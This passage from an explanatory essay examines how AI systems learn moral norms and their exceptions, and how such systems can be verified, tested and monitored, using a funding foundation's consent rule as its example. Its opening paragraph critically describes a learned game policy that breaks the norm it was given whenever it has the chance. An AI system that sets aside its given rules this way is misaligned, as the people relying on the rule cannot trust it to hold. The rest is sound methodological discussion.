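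This behaviour is sensible, but it isn't equity, because the player ignores the norm only when it has no chance of breaking it. Below the threshold it breaks the norm routinely, and the experiment didn't test whether the player could eat a ghost only when there was an unusually good reason. At the foundation, the same method might ignore consent for library repairs and enforce it for every project involving patients, including the one in the outbreak.

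*Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (2026) questions whether the norm-following policy deserves to be called "ethical", partly because it learned from demonstrators who were trying to win and avoid capture as well as spare the ghosts. The policy learned to value all of these goals, so it already makes a tradeoff between them before the orchestrator makes another.

### Deliberating one attribute at a time

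Glazier and colleagues designed a different orchestrator to go with MESC-IRL, their method for learning penalties from behaviour. The orchestrator uses multi-alternative decision field theory (MDFT), a psychological model in which people attend to one attribute of their options at a time and build up preferences as their attention shifts.

Loreggia, Mattei and colleagues, in *Making Human-Like Moral Decisions*, explain the theory with a student choosing lunch, who rates each dish for taste and health. At each step, the student attends to one attribute and compares each dish with the average of the other two. If attention falls on taste first, salad gets 1 − (5 + 2)/2 = −2.5. The calculation for all dishes at once is

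$$V(t) = C\,M\,W(t), \qquad P(t+1) = S\,P(t) + V(t+1)$$

M holds the ratings, W picks out the attribute the student is considering, and C makes the comparison. P is the running score, which starts at zero. S keeps 90% of each dish's previous score and lets similar dishes compete slightly.

| Dish | Taste | Health | Score after attending to taste | Score after then attending to health |
|---|---|---|---|---|
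| Salad | 1 | 5 | −2.5 | 0.79 |
| Burrito | 5 | 1 | 3.5 | 0.15 |
| Vegetable pasta | 2 | 3 | −1.0 | −0.82 |

In the second step, salad's old score shrinks to −2.25, competition with pasta adds 0.04, and its advantage on health adds 3. A student would choose the burrito if they stopped after one step but salad if they stopped after two. Reversing the order of attention would put the burrito ahead after two steps, because the most recent comparison counts in full. Attention shifts at random, so the same student can choose differently on different days.

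In the orchestrator, the options are possible actions and the two attributes are the goal and the norm. An action's rating on each attribute is the probability that the corresponding policy would choose that action. The designer sets how often attention falls on each attribute.

### Comparison with a weighted average

The simplest alternative averages the two policies' probabilities and draws an action from the result. Loreggia and colleagues argue that MDFT can represent choices that no weighted average can. Suppose the goal policy gives three actions probabilities of 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2, while the norm policy gives them 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. People often favour a compromise like the middle action. Under any weighted average, it has a probability of 1/3, and at least one of the others has as much or more. (Option Z had the same trouble under a weighted objective.)

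The general claim is plausible, but the example doesn't seem to work with the formulas above. The middle action always equals the average of the other two, so its score stays at zero while one of the others usually has a positive score. Fuller versions of the theory add random noise at each step, which may produce the effect.

The researchers then compared the orchestrators on 100 random grids of the kind used to test MESC-IRL. At every weighting, the MDFT orchestrator reached the goal in fewer steps than the weighted average, broke fewer constraints and incurred lower penalties. Some of this advantage may have little to do with human-like deliberation. The weighted average draws its actions at random, so it sometimes makes a move that both policies consider poor. MDFT makes such moves less often because it adds up many comparisons and picks the action that comes out ahead. When all the weight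 is on one policy, MDFT always picks that policy's best action, while the weighted average still draws at random. A fairer comparison would use an orchestrator that averages the probabilities and always takes the top action.

For the comparison with people, 185 participants on Mechanical Turk chose roads at intersections that each represented one of the grid's 81 cells. Each road had a speed score and a safety score. The researchers collected about 21 answers per cell and sampled from them to generate 200 "human" journeys.

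At every setting, the MDFT orchestrator produced journeys closer to the human ones than the weighted average did. The best match gave the goal a weight of 0.2 and the norm 0.8, which suggests that people cared much more about safety than speed. Even so, the Jensen–Shannon divergence was 0.26, where 0 is a perfect match and the maximum is 1 (or 0.69, depending on the units), so the imitation was far from exact. No participant travelled a whole route. They chose between printed scores for speed and safety, which is much simpler than deciding whether an emergency justifies breaking a promise.

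### Copying people's bad reasons

All these methods are designed to reproduce human behaviour or judgement. Glazier and colleagues aim to capture "the sometimes irrational decisions made by humans". This makes sense if the system only predicts. Loreggia and colleagues ultimately want to warn people who are about to make an unethical choice, which requires predicting their mistakes. But a system that recommends projects would repeat those mistakes. If a committee tends to waive consent for hospitals run by friends, a more accurate model of the committee will do so more reliably.

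The line-cutting study is less exposed to this problem, because its participants judged other people's conduct and had nothing to gain. They also seemed to consider only the burden on others, not how much the person cutting would benefit. Records of behaviour are likely to show the opposite, since people often break rules for their own benefit. So to learn exceptions, the foundation should ask disinterested people which ones are acceptable rather than look at which ones hospitals have made.

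Disinterested people can still be wrong. Awad and colleagues say their work describes what people think is right, not what is right, and the is-ought argument applies to exceptions as much as to rules. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar warn that existing tests of language models may be inadequate because they mostly check whether a model matches human moral judgements. A system could match people's verdicts on 25 ways to cut in line without learning why any of them is acceptable.

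### Learned exceptions or human override

The best argument for learned exceptions is that some decisions can't wait. When a car has to cross a solid white line to avoid a crash, there is no time to ask anyone. Rigid rules also harm people, such as the unconscious patients in the outbreak, and nobody can list every exception in advance. The line-cutting study suggests that people's exceptions follow patterns that a program can partly learn.

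The alternative is to keep the rule fixed and let people override it. A grants committee has days or weeks to decide, so it has time to do this. The person who grants an exception can give reasons and answer for them. If a system learns to make exceptions for urgency, every hospital has a reason to call its project urgent. Awad and colleagues note that systems trained on examples will err when an exception differs dramatically from anything in the training data.

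When justified exceptions are rare, even a fairly accurate program can grant mostly unjustified ones. Suppose 100 proposals break the consent norm and only 5 of them are justified. If a program judged both kinds correctly 79% of the time, about the accuracy in the line-cutting study, it would allow about 4 of the justified exceptions and 20 of the unjustified ones, so five out of six exceptions it granted would be mistakes. The program would still be useful for choosing which cases a person should review, since it would narrow 100 proposals to about 24. It would miss about one justified case, so hospitals would also need a right to appeal.

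Human override also has a weakness, since a committee that unanimously wants Records could waive consent. As with conflicts between norms, the decision should go to people with no favourite among the projects, ideally including someone who can speak for the patients. Berger and colleagues' results suggest that these reviewers should decide before seeing the program's recommendation, although the experiments didn't cover moral exceptions.

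*Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proposes an architecture for handling violations after they occur. The architecture monitors behaviour, assesses the type of disobedience, and sends each type to a different process. It penalises some disobedience but also logs it as a sign that the norm may need reform. It penalises trolls too, but gives them no influence over reform. This avoids the main fault of copying behaviour, because a violation counts as evidence against a rule only after someone has assessed the reason for it. That assessment is still the hard part, and it is easier when hospitals have to state their reasons than when a program has to guess them.

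The foundation could treat its overrides the same way. If reviewers repeatedly allowed hospitals to use the files of unconscious patients in an emergency, the committee could write that exception into the charter, with a requirement to tell the patients once they recovered.

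## Checking that the learned norms are the intended ones

If the committee writes an emergency exception into its charter, it then has to check that the system follows the new version. There are three separate things to check, and people easily mistake evidence for one of them for evidence about the others:

1. Does the system obey the norm that its designers gave it?
2. Does the learned norm match people's judgements?
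3. Do those judgements express the intended norm?

*Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values* (Tzeng and Dignum, 2025) distinguishes verification, which checks that the software implements the chosen values correctly, from validation, which checks that its decisions fit human values or society's principles. Verification corresponds roughly to the first question. Validation covers the other two, but a system can match the committee's marks perfectly even when the marks are wrong.

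A formal proof can answer only the first question. Suppose the software removes every project with v = 1 before it counts the votes. The winner is always one of the remaining projects, so no set of ballots can make the system recommend a project with v = 1. No amount of testing could establish this for every possible set of ballots. But v comes from the learned norm, and the proof is still valid if the system has learned "reject hospitals", which makes v 1 for the hospital's roof repairs and 0 for a library's plan to share its readers' borrowing records without asking them.

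### Rival rules that fit the same cases

Suppose a film service wants to learn which films are unsuitable for young children, and parents have marked 200 films. Forty are violent horror films, which the parents marked unsuitable. The other 160 are neither horror nor violent, and the parents marked them suitable. "No horror for children" and "no violence for children" both fit all 200 marks. Holding back fifty films as a test wouldn't help tell the rules apart, because both would get all fifty right.

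The rules give different results only when the service handles a new kind of film, such as a gentle ghost story or a war film. Two other rules also fit the 200 marks, one that forbids films with either feature and one that forbids only films with both.

| Rule | Gentle ghost story | War film |
|---|---|---|
| No horror | Forbidden | Allowed |
| No violence | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Neither horror nor violence | Forbidden | Forbidden |
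| No film that is both | Allowed | Allowed |

Asking the parents about the ghost story eliminates two of the four rules, and asking about the war film then leaves one. Since n yes-or-no questions can separate up to 2ⁿ rules, a few well-chosen questions can rule out more candidates than hundreds of random ones. The service would list the rules that fit every mark so far, find or invent a film that divides those rules as evenly as possible between yes and no, ask the parents about it, and drop the rules that don't match their answer.

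This method can only distinguish between rules on the list. If the parents really object to films that cause nightmares, and nobody has recorded which films do, they might forbid the ghost story and allow the war film. The service would then wrongly settle on "no horror". Questions that distinguish between the rules may also be close calls for the person answering. People often change their answers to close calls, so it's worth asking more than one person.

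### When mistakes look like values

Even a well-chosen question won't reveal the intended norm if the person answering makes a mistake. Suppose Ben marks a proposal acceptable although it lacks consent. He may think consent is unnecessary, or he may have missed the line about it.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone can't distinguish what people want from the errors they make in pursuing it. They describe a person as a reward R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into actions and includes all the person's biases. The observer knows the person's whole policy π and looks for a pair that produces it:

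$$p(R) = \pi$$

Many pairs do. If a hospital's manager always asks patients for consent, all of these explanations fit:

| What the manager wants | How the manager acts on it |
|---|---|
| To respect patients' consent | Sensibly |
| The exact opposite | By always doing what serves that aim worst |
| Nothing | By a fixed habit |
| To do whatever the manager in fact does | By taking the best immediate reward at each step |

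The usual remedy is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair, and find that this doesn't help. The second explanation is about as simple as the first, because reversing both the aim and the planner takes very little extra code. The last two are among the simplest possible, because they need little more than a description of the behaviour itself. A realistic account of a person also has to specify their particular biases, so it is probably longer. (Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this last step but don't prove it, and the results assume a reasonable programming language.)

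Another film can settle whether parents object to horror or violence, but more observations can't resolve this ambiguity, because some pair of each kind fits whatever the manager does next. An observer therefore needs assumptions about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions.

The foundation could assume that an answer Ben gives after rereading the proposal and hearing objections reflects his norm better than a quick mark does. This is sensible, but no record of his behaviour could prove it. Learning methods also rely on such assumptions, often less visibly. The Bradley–Terry model, for example, assumes that people's errors are random, so a mistake that everyone makes appears in the results as a shared preference.

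### What a clean test result shows

The second question is easier to answer with numbers. The foundation can run the system on new cases and have people check each result. If the system breaks the norm at a rate p, the chance of seeing no violations in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper bound on the violation rate:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

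With no violations in 300 random cases, the bound on the violation rate is about 1%, because a higher true rate would produce a clean result less than 5% of the time. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, gives the number of clean trials needed as 29 for a bound of 10%, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. The foundation's thirty marked proposals would give a bound of 9.5%, but only if it had used none of them for learning. A single violation among 300 cases raises the bound from 1% to about 1.6%.

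The calculation assumes that the test cases are a random sample of the cases the system will meet in use, so three hundred lightly edited copies of one proposal count as little more than one case. Kaur (2026) adds in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that a good result must reflect a general property of the system, not just that it has learned to pass that particular test.

The labels also have to be right. If the people checking the results notice only half the real violations, the bound doubles to 2%, and if they notice one in ten, it rises to about 10%. Medical researchers have the same problem when a drug trial finds no side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises them to ask how thoroughly the trial's investigators looked for harm, how many patients they included and for how long.

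Counting violations does not show whether the system excludes too much, because a system that excluded every project would never break the norm. The committee should therefore also count the acceptable projects that the system excludes. The tests of MESC-IRL had the opposite problem. They counted only false positives, so they would not have detected a system that excluded too little.

### Rare cases and grave ones

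The violation rate can be low overall but high in the cases that matter most. Suppose only 5% of proposals involve personal records. A random sample of 300 would contain about 15 of them, and if the system handled all 15 without a violation, the upper bound on its violation rate for such proposals would still be 18%. A system that mishandled one in six of them would have about a 6% chance of passing. The foundation would do better to draw its 300 test cases from proposals that involve personal records.

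Random testing becomes impractical for very rare harms. Kaur calculates how much a clean result, meaning a test that finds no harms, should shift the odds from a given harm rate towards half that rate. With 520 test prompts, the odds shift by a factor of about 14 for a rate of 1%, but only 1.3 for a rate of 0.1%. Even with 100,000 prompts, a clean result shifts the odds by less than a factor of two if the rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000.

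Testers learn more from each case if an unsafe system would probably fail it and a safe one would probably pass. In an invented example, Kaur considers an attack that succeeds against 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones. One failed attack is as much evidence of safety as a clean result on about 4,400 ordinary prompts at the 0.1% rate. An attack that succeeds against 90% of both kinds gives no evidence when it fails. The foundation could write proposals that mention patients' files only in a technical appendix. The failure rate on these proposals would show whether the system can miss something serious, though not how often it errs in ordinary use.

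These tests all check for known kinds of failure. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) estimates the chance that the next case will reveal a new kind. The classic Good–Turing estimate divides the number of kinds seen only once by the number of cases. If 200 test proposals reveal four kinds of failure, two of which appear only once, the estimate is 2/200, or 1%.

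A tester who keeps checking the estimate and stops when it looks low will tend to stop too early. Li and colleagues therefore construct an upper bound that remains valid however often the tester checks. On records of real coding sessions with AI agents, their bound was tighter than a Good–Turing bound that is valid for only one check. They also extend the method to test cases that differ from those in use and to imperfect labels from a language model. Someone still has to recognise each new failure, and a misspelled name counts as much as a leaked medical file in the bound.

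### A short exam for a norm that someone can write down

Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Value Alignment Verification*, designed a kind of driving test for robots. The tester already has a formula for what the robot should value, and wants to check that the robot's own values lead to the same behaviour. The robot's reward is a weighted sum of features, with weights w′. The basic method has five steps:

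1. Work out the best actions in every situation according to the tester's own reward.
2. For each best action a and worse action b, calculate the features Φ that the tester would expect to follow from each. The robot's weights must satisfy w′ · (Φₐ − Φ_b) > 0.
3. Remove every condition that follows from the others.
4. Turn the remaining conditions into questions about which of two courses of action the robot prefers.
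5. Pass the robot only if it answers every question correctly.

The third step shortens the exam. If a system puts consent above equal access and equal access above punctual accounts, there is no need to ask whether it puts consent above punctual accounts. In one grid world, the goal added 50 points, each ordinary cell subtracted 1 and each water cell subtracted 50. Two questions were enough to test any robot: whether it preferred reaching the goal to wandering over more ordinary cells, and whether it preferred crossing ordinary cells to crossing water.

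People usually can't write down such a formula, so Brown and colleagues also built exams from a person's choices between pairs of simulated car journeys. When the choices came from a simulated person, the best exams classified every robot correctly, and one of them needed only six questions selected from 100 choices. In a pilot with real people's choices, the exam was 72% accurate.

The proofs assume that the robot acts rationally on its weights and uses the same features as the tester. If a film system has no feature for violence, questions about its weights can't reveal how it treats violent films. When the tester can ask only which action the robot would take, an exact test is impossible, partly because the robot may act differently the next time. The exam also assumes that the tester's values are correct, so it can't answer the third question.

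### Returning no system unless it passes

The foundation could also build the test into the learning method. Thomas, da Silva and colleagues, in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, call such methods Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's novels. The user defines a measure of bad behaviour g, which is zero or below when behaviour is acceptable, and chooses the largest acceptable chance of failure, δ. The algorithm a, given data D, must satisfy

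$$\Pr\big(g(a(D)) \le 0\big) \ge 1 - \delta$$

If the foundation wants a violation rate of at most 5%, g is the violation rate minus 0.05. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. Split the data into two parts.
2. Use the first part to find a candidate that should perform well and is likely to pass the test.
3. Use the second part to calculate an upper bound on g for that candidate.
4. Return the candidate if the bound is zero or below. Otherwise, return "No Solution Found".

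With thirty marked proposals, the foundation might keep fifteen for the safety test. Even if the candidate made no mistakes on them, the bound on its violation rate would be 18%, so the algorithm would return nothing. Establishing a 5% bound with 95% confidence would take 59 cases without a mistake, or 600 with Hoeffding's inequality, a general-purpose tool that Thomas and colleagues also use. An empty result would be frustrating, but it would be correct, because the committee would have too little evidence.

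Thomas and colleagues tested the approach by predicting the university grades of 43,303 Brazilian students from their entrance exams. Standard methods predicted grades that were too high for men and too low for women, with a gap of about 0.3 on a four-point scale, according to the team's UMass website, *AI Safety*. The new method kept the gap within 0.05, with about 95% confidence.

In a second test, on simulated patients with diabetes, a standard method often proposed insulin doses that made low blood sugar more common, even though its objective penalised low blood sugar. The Seldonian method never did so in 200 trials. The user has to know how to recognise a bad day in a patient's records, but not which settings are dangerous. The 2025 paper *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* applies the same kind of test to language models.

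The guarantee applies to one run of the procedure and no longer holds if a developer keeps testing new versions until one passes. If ten versions each break the norm 1% of the time and each is tested on 300 new cases, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will show no violations. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) also points out that a Seldonian algorithm can't regulate a system that someone else has already trained. A foundation that bought a finished system could run the safety test on it, but the test wouldn't repair the system if it failed.

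Thomas and colleagues say that their framework doesn't give machines a sense of morality or prevent bad behaviour that the user never considered. If the committee's definition of a violation doesn't cover files without names, the algorithm can guarantee a low violation rate and still recommend projects that Dan considers serious breaches.

### Right action and common action

The meaning of a test's labels depends on the question used to produce them. "Is it right to use patients' files without asking?" and "Do hospitals use patients' files without asking?" can have opposite answers. A foundation that used a language model to label thousands of test cases could easily confuse the two questions.

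*Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) measured how far apart the answers can be. It tested six language models from 2024 and 2025, using 1,296 prompts in total. In each scenario, someone witnesses a crime by a stranger, colleague, friend or relative, and the crimes ranged from minor to critical. The models answered one of three questions about each scenario: whether it is right to report the crime, whether people report it, or whether the model itself would.

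The models favoured reporting in more than 90% of cases on average when asked what is right, but predicted it in only about half when asked what people do, and much less often for friends and relatives. Their own decisions followed their answers about what is right. On the same scenarios, a system that always recommended reporting would therefore score above 90% against labels for what is right and about 50% against labels for what people do.

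It is unclear how accurately the models predict human behaviour. The researchers compared the predictions for 80 scenarios with the answers of four human annotators, and found an average error of about 23 percentage points. But the annotators judged whether each crime should be reported, which is closer to a moral judgment than a prediction of behaviour. The study also didn't observe what real witnesses do.

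The format of a test can affect the result as much as its topic. Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, tested reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. One reward model scored 39.4% on a set of everyday moral judgements when a fixed question preceded every item, and 99.6% when the prompt gave explicit instructions. The lower score reflected the test's format rather than a failure to learn the norm.

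Averages can also mislead. The same model scored 97.7% on questions about character traits but 42.1% on questions about which situation is more pleasant, before the researchers reworded the prompts. A foundation's system could be 90% accurate on all norms combined and still perform poorly on consent.

### Testing for moral competence

Even a high score with carefully worded labels may not show that a system can handle a new case. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) criticises moral tests that rely on prepackaged scenarios, assess verdicts more than reasoning, and don't check whether a model detects missing information.

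All three criticisms apply to a test that summarises a proposal as "The hospital will use patients' files without consent." Someone has already found the important fact and given it to the system. In the real proposal, the only sign of it might be a phrase on page 14, "draw on existing clinical data", with no mention of consent. A competent reviewer would notice the phrase and ask the hospital whether it refers to patients' files. The foundation could test whether the system does the same by giving it full proposals that omit the relevant facts and counting a request for those facts as the correct answer.

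Haas, Bridgers and colleagues (*Nature*, 2026) describe a related difficulty, the "facsimile problem", in which a model may imitate moral reasoning without understanding it. They recommend combining tests of competence with adversarial tests designed to expose its absence. For the foundation, an adversarial test could change one fact at a time. The verdict should change when patients' written consent is added, but not when the hospital's name is replaced. If both changes have the same effect, the system's explanation about respecting patients deserves little trust.

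Such tests are more informative than a single accuracy score, but someone still has to decide which facts should matter. People in different places may reasonably disagree about this, which is why Haas and colleagues also name moral pluralism as a challenge.

### Letting patients read the rules

The committee's own judgements can't show whether it has overlooked something, so people outside it need to examine the norm. If the learned norm consists of readable rules, the foundation could show patients and hospitals each rule along with several cases that it decides. These reviewers would predict each verdict before seeing it, which shows whether they understand the rule the way the program applies it. They would then say whether they agree with the verdict, and their objections would become new cases for the committee to consider.

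This is the most direct check on the third question. A patient might notice at once that a rule protects names but lets researchers combine a postcode, birth date and diagnosis. Tzeng and Dignum say that interpretability and explanation support both verification and validation.

But people reviewing the rules can criticise a rule more easily than they can notice that one is missing. They may also approve the words "personal records" without knowing that the program recognises such records only when a file includes a name. Testing the program on cases would catch that problem, so reading the rules can't replace the other checks. Patients who volunteer to review rules may worry more about privacy than most patients do.

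### After the system goes into use

A system that passes every test can still fail later because its cases change. Suppose it shortlists 60% of sound applications and no unsound ones, and half the applications from each of a city's two districts, north and south, are sound. It then shortlists 30% of all applications from each district and passes the equal selection test. If only a quarter of southern applications are sound the next year, it shortlists 15% of southern applications and fails that test. It still passes the equal opportunity test, because it shortlists 60% of sound applications in each district. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) proves in general that some fairness criteria still hold after this kind of change, while others can fail.

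If the foundation can predict the change, it can allow for it in advance. *A Survey on Preserving Fairness Guarantees in Changing Environments* (2022) describes a version of the Seldonian test for cases where the future share of each group is known or lies within known limits. The algorithm returns a system only if the system is likely to be fair under those conditions. The test doesn't cover changes that nobody predicted, such as a new technique for identifying patients from files without names.

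Monitoring can catch some of these. The foundation could take four steps:

1. Record the facts, norms and result for every proposal.
2. Ask people to judge a random sample of recommended and excluded projects without seeing the system's verdicts.
3. Check the facts afterwards, for example by asking the hospital for its signed consent forms.
4. Decide in advance how many errors will suspend the system.

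The sample needs to include excluded projects because the foundation would otherwise never learn that it had wrongly rejected one.

Monitoring is unlikely to give a small foundation a useful statistical bound. A foundation that funds four projects a year would need almost 75 years to collect 299 clean cases. With twenty funded projects, Kaur's formula implies that one confirmed violation is stronger evidence than a clean record when the violation rate being tested is below about 3.5%. The foundation should therefore investigate every complaint and make it easy for patients to complain, although patients who don't know that a project used their files won't complain.

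The norm can also change. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2025), a review of 172 papers, concludes that alignment is an ongoing process between people and machines. To detect a change, the committee could mark the same thirty old proposals again each year without looking at its earlier marks. If members were as inconsistent as people in the kidney study, and all the proposals were controversial, each member would change about six of the thirty marks even if the norm stayed the same. If many more change, the committee will need evidence beyond the marks to work out whether its norm has shifted or its members have become careless.
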